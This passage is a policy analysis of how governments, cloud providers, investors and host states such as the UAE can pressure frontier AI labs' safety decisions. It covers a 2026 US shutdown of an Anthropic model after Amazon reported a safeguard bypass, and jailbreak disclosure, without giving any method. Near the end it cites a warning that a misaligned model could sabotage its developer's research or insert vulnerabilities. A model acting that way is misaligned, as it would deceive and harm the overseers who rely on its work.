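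OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew that if they did not follow the path in the executive order, his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person told Axios in June that the order against Anthropic amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare cross the White House.

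The GPT-5.6 preview is unusually clear evidence that a government changed a lab's safety decision. OpenAI said it staggered the release because the government asked it to, and that this was not its preferred way to launch models. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so it might have agreed to a preview anyway, but the shutdown must have made refusal look riskier. No cloud company is known to have played any part.

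### Amazon as informant

Amazon acted as an informant. There is no sign that it threatened Anthropic's computing, funding or sales on Bedrock, or that officials asked it to. It did not need a partner's inside knowledge, because Fable 5 was on public sale and another customer could have run similar tests. Its advantage was access to officials who trusted it. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary within hours, and the NSA was soon checking Amazon's work. An unknown researcher with the same finding would probably have waited much longer for an answer.

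Amazon's motive remains uncertain. Its large shareholding in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, and the shutdown took Fable 5 off its own cloud, which both count against the idea that it wanted to hurt Anthropic. It may simply have thought the flaw was dangerous. But it also competes with Anthropic and depends on the administration's goodwill, so it stood to gain from helping officials. An informant with mixed motives can still be right about a flaw, so independent testing matters more than the informant's reasons.

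### Did the order make anyone safer?

The new classifier closed the gap that Amazon had found, and officials will see more of Anthropic's future models before release. But if Anthropic's comparison is correct, attackers could have got the same help from other models throughout the shutdown, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them. People who were using either model to fix their software lost access to it for at least two weeks.

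The stricter classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Suppose customers send ten million coding requests a day, of which 100 are malicious (invented figures). If the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless ones, it disrupts about 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop some of those 100. The older model still answers most of the blocked requests, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than none. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article whose publisher discloses a seat on Amazon's board, reports that some users complained of restricted coding and of blocked answers to basic biology questions.

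The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and not objected, but Amazon's researchers then found the bypass within two days. More testing before release could be the most valuable result of this episode, as more time and access may help testers find such flaws earlier. It will not remove the need for a sensible way to handle flaws that appear after launch.

The order could also discourage people from reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. After June, a company that finds a fault in its partner's model knows that mentioning it to an official could take the model off the market within a day, so it may prefer to tell only the lab. Labs may also share less with the government, as the policy researcher Ben Murphy warned (quoted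 in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). However, labs now have a strong reason to take a partner's report seriously the first time.

The order probably improved one safeguard slightly but did considerable harm to legitimate users. That judgement would change if the NSA had evidence of a much more dangerous bypass. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could have led to the same fix while requiring officials to state the danger and let Anthropic respond before they shut the model down.

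## Do governments outside the United States have a similar hold?

Several foreign governments own shares in the leading labs through state investment funds, and a few host data centres that the labs use or plan to use. There is no documented case of a foreign government using such a tie, or a cloud company, to change a lab's safety decision. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ties to the labs, but it depends on American chips, which gives Washington more leverage over the UAE than the UAE has over any lab.

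### State funds among the shareholders

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the emirates, invests in AI mainly through a company called MGX. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Qatar invests through the Qatar Investment Authority, and Singapore through two state-owned investors, GIC and Temasek.

The table gives the total that each funding round raised from all investors, because the state funds rarely disclose their own part.

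| Lab | State investor | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $13bn in September 2025, $30bn in February 2026, $65bn in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX and Temasek | $65bn in May 2026, with GIC as a co-leader |
| OpenAI | MGX | $6.6bn in October 2024, talks about $30bn in October 2026 |
| xAI | MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | $20bn in January 2026 |

The business news site Zawya reported Qatar's three investments in Anthropic, and an announcement by GIC (2026) lists the other investors in the May round. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the talks about $30 billion.

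These shares bring few votes. At the May round's valuation of $965 billion, its investors together bought about 6.7% of Anthropic. State funds would have less than 5% of the votes even if they had bought the entire round, because the founders' special share carries just over half. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the board. The funds that backed xAI became shareholders in SpaceX when it bought the lab in February 2026, and Elon Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes.

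### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was slower than its competitors to seek money from the Gulf. It had earlier declined Saudi investment, as The American Bazaar notes. But in 2024, an Abu Dhabi state company bought about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, in a Slack message that WIRED obtained and published in part. He acknowledged that the plan would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* notes that he had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He now argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to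 stay at the frontier without some of it.

Amodei also wrote that such an investor could have some "soft power" even without votes, because a lab will find it harder to refuse other requests from a fund that might invest in its next round. He worried that the largest sums might come only with such requests attached. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them, and to "hold firm" if investors made them.

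According to the memo, Anthropic would accept only narrow, purely financial investments and would keep opposing large AI data centres in the Gulf. Amodei thought that if nobody blocked the data centres, labs would compete for advantage by forming ever closer ties with the region's governments. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called Anthropic's dilemma troubling but potentially unavoidable.

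Six weeks later, Anthropic named Qatar's fund as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The soft power that Amodei described was a concern at the time because Anthropic needed investors' money to pay for its computing. Anthropic no longer needs that money, so a Gulf fund that refused to invest again would do it little harm.

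OpenAI is more exposed. If its costs continued to exceed its revenue by as much as in 2025, the $30 billion under discussion in October would cover the gap for about 17 months. OpenAI was also talking to the American asset manager BlackRock, so MGX was not the only possible source of the money. No public evidence shows that MGX has asked OpenAI for anything related to safety.

### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE?

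OpenAI's main overseas data-centre project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls it the first Stargate project outside the United States and says the company worked closely with the US government on the deal. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

G42, an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoun controls, is building the site. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's website. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably also owns the chips, which would make OpenAI a customer that helps operate the site.

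*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by early December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that these buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $7.6 billion. It projects that the full gigawatt will be ready around January 2028, with about eight times as much computing power.

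Saudi Arabia has made similar plans with xAI. In November 2025 the lab and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom. Humain put $3 billion into xAI a few months later.

### What could the host switch off?

A host government can cut off computing capacity that a lab is already using, whereas an investor can only withhold future funding, which the lab usually has months to find elsewhere. Abu Dhabi controls the electricity supply, the network connections and the entry of foreign staff, so it could shut down Stargate UAE within hours, whatever the contracts say. It could also seize the machines. If they were running one of OpenAI's models, someone with physical access might manage to copy the weights.

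The threat would be modest at first. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. The first 200 megawatts would equal roughly a tenth of that, and a smaller share of what it has now. OpenAI could probably serve the region's users from other sites, though more slowly. A full gigawatt would be harder to replace, although OpenAI's other sites should also have grown by 2028.

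Carrying out the threat would also hurt Abu Dhabi. G42 would have billions of dollars' worth of idle chips, and the US government would have good reason to stop it from buying more. Abu Dhabi could more plausibly hint that OpenAI's choices would affect the next phase of the campus. Its leverage as host would then resemble an investor's, since both depend on something the lab hopes to get later. Sheikh Tahnoun could use both kinds of leverage, because he oversees both MGX and G42.

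Other states can also shut down a data centre. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran's armed forces have also named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Emirati officials are considering spreading its later phases across the country, putting some buildings underground and adding air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The risk of attack gives labs a reason to keep essential work out of the Gulf, which would reduce the host government's leverage over them.

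### Washington's hold over the host

Stargate UAE needs American chips, and the US government decides who in the UAE may have them. According to SemiAnalysis, the terms announced in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies. The first approvals came that October, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States, and covered only American companies such as Oracle (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). G42 received approval in November.

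The rules changed again in July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies can, but state-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify through them.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
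- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have "become U.S. companies".

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42's executives have reportedly explored selling a majority stake to American companies. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* presents these talks as the last in a series of concessions. G42 first removed its equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, then accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, which received a board seat and audit rights. By February 2026, G42 was building a system to let US officials check who was using its clusters.

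The Commerce Department also made chip exports to G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish these requirements. The known conditions are meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and none concerns what OpenAI's models may refuse to do. But officials who can delay the chips for Stargate UAE have one more way to pressure OpenAI, and unpublished conditions make such pressure harder to notice.

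Anthropic is not on the list of eight American companies. The simpler explanation is that it opposed large data centres in the Gulf and has no known plans to build one there. The omission could also look like a punishment, because the rule took effect ten days after the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could apply to join the list, and officials would have 30 days to decide.

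### Europe and Britain as customers

European governments and companies rely heavily on American cloud providers. The research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and that all European providers together had about 15%. This dependence gives the US government leverage over Europeans. Its June 2026 ban on foreign users showed that it can cut them off from a model, and its sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor showed that it can make an individual's email account a legal risk for Microsoft.

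The US government can also obtain data that American cloud companies hold abroad, because the 2018 CLOUD Act lets US courts order the companies to hand it over. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

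As customers, European governments have little power over a frontier lab's safety policy. They can refuse to buy a model, but they are a small part of the market and would have to find a substitute.

### Europe and Britain as regulators

European governments have much more power as regulators, and can use it directly on a lab. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable models, require their developers to reduce serious risks and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current rate of sales.

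EU law also places duties on cloud companies, but some of them make it easier for customers to leave. Under the Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, a European customer can switch providers on no more than two months' notice, and cloud companies must stop charging switching fees in January 2027. The law will do little for Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent most of their computing in the United States. The British and EU merger reviews of the labs' partnerships with cloud companies imposed no safety conditions.

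Britain can give technology companies secret orders. In early 2025, according to press reports, it ordered Apple to create a way into its users' encrypted backups. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain. US officials objected, and Britain reportedly withdrew the order, then issued a narrower one covering only British users. Although the case involved no AI lab or supplier, a cloud company that received a similar demand about a lab could also respond by withdrawing the product from Britain. The public might not find out, because British law forbids companies to reveal such orders.

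### Plans for sovereign computing

Many European politicians want "sovereign" computing, meaning data centres that a foreign government cannot switch off. The EU plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. But Stanciuc reported that by October 2026 Europe had firmly committed only about €1 billion to its €30 billion AI programme. That is far less than Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Those two buildings should have more than 40 times the computing power of Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

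Amazon offers a partial alternative. In January 2026 it opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with staff who live in the EU and systems that can keep running if their links to the rest of Amazon fail. Amazon still owns it, so a US order to the parent company could conflict with European law.

Even a fully European data centre would probably use Nvidia chips, and the US government could limit the supply of new ones. It also wouldn't run Claude or GPT unless the labs agreed. Such data centres would help Europe run its own or openly available models during a dispute. They would give European governments leverage over an American lab only if the lab rented space in them, which would put those governments in a position similar to Abu Dhabi's.

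### Cases of direct pressure

Foreign governments have changed labs' safeguards by controlling access to their own markets. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, after users made sexualised images of women and children with it. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. California's attorney general was also investigating, so foreign pressure was only part of the reason.

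Neither case involved an investor, a host or a cloud company. A government that can block a product at home has less need to pressure a lab through a third party, at least when it wants stricter safeguards for its own citizens. Indirect pressure would be more useful if the government wanted a lab to loosen a rule or change its behaviour worldwide.

Private pressure of that kind could easily have gone unnoticed, since an investor can make its wishes known in conversation. It seems most likely in OpenAI's relationship with the UAE, because the country invests in OpenAI, hosts its data centre and is a growing customer. In November 2026 Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering uses of AI from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). If OpenAI loosened a rule on surveillance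 or political content soon after such a deal, the timing would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that Abu Dhabi had asked for the change.

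## Can a lab protect itself, and do the ties sometimes protect it?

Government pressure through a cloud company works only if the government has leverage over the company, the company has leverage over the lab and is willing to use it, the lab cannot replace the company in time, and the lab changes its decision as a result. A lab can protect itself by preventing any one of these conditions. It can do little about the government's leverage over the cloud company, but it has several ways to make the other conditions less likely.

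| Defence | What it makes less likely | Main cost | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several cloud suppliers | The lab cannot replace a supplier in time | More outsiders learn about its business | Anthropic and, increasingly, OpenAI |
| Several kinds of chip | The same | Years of software work | Anthropic |
| Leased data centres | A cloud company has a hold on the lab | Commitments of up to 20 years | Anthropic, on a small scale so far |
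| Cash reserves | The lab gives in for lack of money | Existing owners hold a smaller share | Anthropic |
| Public listing | The lab needs a partner's investment | A share price that reacts to threats | Anthropic |
| Founder control | Investors force a change of policy | Nobody outside can correct the founders | Anthropic |
| Longer notice periods | The lab cannot replace a supplier in time | The lab usually has to stay longer too | Unclear, since most contracts are confidential |
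| A ban on acting on informal requests | The supplier is willing to apply pressure | A higher price, and breaches are hard to prove | No known case |
| Published rules on government demands | Pressure stays secret | Officials may share less | Only for requests about user data |

### Several suppliers and several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. It has built its own software to assign work to different chips and clouds, and Forlini reported that this took "years of significant investment". A lab without such software would have to build much of it in the middle of a dispute.

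Leaving a supplier in a hurry would still be expensive. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note from the data company PitchBook, estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and slower service. The contract was then worth $1.25 billion a month and is heading for about $3.1 billion. If the cost of moving grows in line with the contract, it would now be $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic could afford that if another supplier had enough chips to rent out.

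Having several suppliers protects a lab much less against a government that can press all of them, as Hegseth tried to do in February. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called Hegseth's order "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026).

Even so, officials would find it harder to press five companies quietly than one. Any of the five might refuse, leak the request, or offer the lab more chips to win its business. Officials may find a public order simpler, but the lab can challenge it in court, and a judge suspended Hegseth's order within a month. Using several cloud companies may not stop a determined government, but it pushes officials towards methods that courts can review.

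Using more suppliers also gives more companies a chance to inform on the lab. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance per year of telling officials something that leads them to act (an invented figure). A lab with one supplier faces a 10% risk each year, while a lab with five independent suppliers faces a 41% risk. In return, any one supplier can take away at most a fifth of the lab's computing instead of all of it. The lab can reduce the risk of being informed on by refusing suppliers early access to its models, but that would not have prevented Amazon's warning about Fable 5, which was already on sale.

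### Leased data centres

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies by leasing its own sites. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic commits to the building first and the chips later, so it can install whichever kind is available. Its first data centre of this type opened this year.

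Some of the power and building contracts last 20 years. Anthropic has to pay for the computing even if it doesn't use it, and must cover fuel costs without a cap. Its leases on Broadcom's equipment last only five years, so some power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. If revenue is lower than expected, these obligations could leave Anthropic short of money and looking for help from the partners it wanted to depend on less.

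Anthropic already relies on cloud providers and chip partners for some of its financing. According to the prospectus, they have supported part of the build-out with capital or credit. In June, Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that Anthropic had discussed getting Google's financial support for its data center leases. Google would probably find it hard to withdraw a guarantee it had signed, so any leverage it gains is mainly over future sites.

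A leased site also needs permits and electricity, which officials may be able to delay. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. New data centres also do not protect the nearly half of Anthropic's sales that come through cloud companies.

### Longer notice and larger reserves

Anthropic typically has to order computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so SpaceX's 90 days' notice is far too short to build a replacement. The table below shows how much a longer notice period would help. It assumes that SpaceX supplies 35% of Anthropic's computing and that no replacement arrives until 18 months after notice, which is a pessimistic case. The last column shows what Anthropic would have to pay SpaceX during the notice period if Anthropic ended the agreement instead.

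| Notice period | Time without a replacement | Computing lost, in months of normal use | Anthropic's cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 15 months | 5.3 | $9bn |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2.1 | $37bn |
| 18 months | None | 0 | $56bn |

Anthropic could ask for a clause that requires 18 months' notice from SpaceX and only 90 days' from itself, but SpaceX would presumably charge a lot for it.

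Cash makes it easier for a lab to refuse a demand and absorb the losses that follow. Anthropic's reserves of more than $200 billion are many times what it feared losing in 2026 over the Pentagon dispute. Losing half of its cloud marketplace sales would cost it about $16 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, which it could bear for some time. But it also needs those reserves in case revenue falls short of its computing commitments, and money can't buy replacement computing capacity if other suppliers have no spare chips.

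### A public listing and founder control

Now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, it needs money from Amazon or Google less. Listing also makes some kinds of pressure more visible, because a listed US company generally has to report the early termination of a major contract within four business days. But the company does not have to find out why the supplier ended the contract, and a late delivery of chips might never appear in a filing.

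The drawback is that officials can now hurt the company by lowering its share price. When the Pentagon announced the supply-chain designation in February, one prediction market's estimate of Anthropic's value at listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to the blog post *Mantic Monday*. Traders seem to have expected Anthropic to win in court. A threat with a better legal basis could have a more lasting effect.

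Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Shareholders who bought after reading this will find it harder to claim they were not warned of these risks.

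If investors complain anyway, they cannot outvote the founders. Founder control is therefore the most direct protection for a policy investors dislike, but it protects only policies the founders want to keep. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down development on its own, and outside shareholders who wanted a slowdown could not force one. Founder control also means officials need to persuade or frighten only a few people.

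Employees may matter as much as the voting rules. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that in March some investors thought Amodei could not give in to the Pentagon without alienating an important group of staff and customers. A lab has a strong reason to refuse a policy change that would make its researchers leave.

### Promises to resist

Cloud companies have made some promises of this kind to other customers. In April 2025 Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe, including one to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations there. Fortune reported that if Microsoft lost in court, European partners could use code that it would store in Switzerland. The promise covers only formal orders, so it would not apply if an official phoned to ask for a particular customer's chips to be delayed.

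A lab could ask for a broader clause. For example, the cloud company could agree to suspend service only for unpaid bills, a serious breach of contract or a written order with legal force. It could also agree to tell the lab within two days if an official raised the lab's policies with it, unless the law forbade this. If it broke either promise, it would owe the lab a fixed sum. The cloud company might welcome such a clause, because it could tell the official that its contract prevented it from suspending service.

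Enforcing the clause would be difficult because a supplier could pass off pressure as an ordinary delay. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out a similar weakness in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, where OpenAI can enforce its limits only by walking away. A lab that depends on its supplier is in a worse position, since leaving would seriously harm it. A fixed penalty would help only if the lab could prove what had happened.

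Labs could also publish rules for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish counts of government requests for user data. They could promise to do the same for any request from an official or a business partner to change a safeguard, with a delay when the request describes a flaw they haven't fixed yet. Officials might then share fewer warnings, which would be a loss if the warnings were good.

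A proposed law would put some of this duty on the government. The JAWBONE Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, would let people sue officials who coerce, or try to coerce, online services and AI providers into acting against lawful speech. EFF, a digital rights group, says it would also create a system for disclosing officials' communications with these companies about users' speech. Wyden argued that the companies are "highly susceptible to government pressure", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*.

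Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, calls the bill a sensible start. The bill would help a lab most if an official wanted to punish the lab for its public statements. It might not cover a request to lift a usage ban, because the ban may not count as speech. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Do powerful investors protect a lab?

The ties that give cloud companies a hold over labs may also give them a strong reason to defend labs, because punishing Anthropic hurts some of the largest companies in the country. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in February that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes if Hegseth got his way (Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described the dispute as a possible turning point for the American AI industry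 and its investors. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis* cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the order backlog at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or $748 billion.

Some lobbying of this kind took place in March. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to the Pentagon objecting to the use of a supply-chain designation in a contract dispute. Groups representing Google and Apple urged President Trump to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). Some of Anthropic's investors also approached their contacts in the administration.

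The lobbying probably achieved little. The council's letter was dated 4 March, a day after the Pentagon made the designation, so it cannot be the reason the designation was so much narrower than Hegseth's original post. Private calls may have started earlier, but the limits in the statutes explain the narrower version well enough.

The investors were also mainly defending Anthropic's sales. Reuters reported that their discussions focused on avoiding a ban that covered all Pentagon contractors, and that some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. However, investors' silence is weak evidence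 that they were indifferent, since one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

Anthropic's investors were divided over its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Mathews expected the largest shareholders to have the most influence, and they also have the most business at stake.

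An investor who cares only about money will defend a safety policy as long as keeping it costs less than abandoning it. If a government threat would cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on its shares, so it would have good reason to lobby against the threat. But if Anthropic could end the dispute by lifting a ban, at a loss of only 1% of its value, Amazon would lose less by urging Anthropic to lift it. A larger stake gives Amazon more reason both to lobby the government and to press Anthropic.

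In March, keeping the bans helped Anthropic's business in one respect, as Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store and the company reported record sign-ups. Investors would have less reason to support a safeguard that the public had never heard of, or one that annoyed customers. The ties therefore give a lab some protection against being destroyed, but much less against pressure to change its policy.

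### Labs that belong to a cloud company

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI cannot use most of these defences, because no contract separates them from their parent companies. The parent already has leverage over the lab, and the lab cannot move its work to another supplier. If each of the three remaining conditions had an 80% chance of being true (the same made-up figure as before), pressure would succeed about half the time, compared with a third for an independent lab. The real difference could be larger, because the parent's managers can change the lab's policy themselves.

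Press reports in 2021 said DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks. The remaining protection is internal rules, which managers can rewrite. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.

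Staff still object, but with less success. Ma (2026) reported in February that employees at hyperscalers, including Microsoft and Amazon, had demanded that managers stop the Pentagon from using their AI products without restrictions. Both companies took on classified military work anyway. A company could better protect its own lab by letting an independent safety committee delay releases and publish its reasons, but the company would give up some control.

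Officials who want to influence DeepMind have to press Google, which has the resources to resist for a long time. But Google has a search business, a cloud business and an antitrust appeal to protect, so officials have more to bargain with than they would with DeepMind alone.

### Models kept for internal use

If a lab lets only its own staff use a model, cloud marketplaces have nothing to withdraw, and customers cannot test the model and report its faults to officials. The model can still be valuable to the lab. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research.

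Internal models still run mostly on rented machines. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion was for computing, about 73% of the computing bill went to other things, presumably mostly research and training. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes salaries and other costs. A lab that suddenly lost a supplier would probably keep its paying customers online first and cut back its internal work.

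The government can also directly restrict a model that a lab uses only internally. The June export controls applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company would have needed a licence to let them use Mythos 5 even if it had never sold the model.

Keeping a model internal also has a safety drawback. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine the company's research or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and future models. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice such problems in an internal model. The earlier access that Anthropic has promised government testers would help, but Amazon's researchers could not have found the fault in Fable 5 if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.
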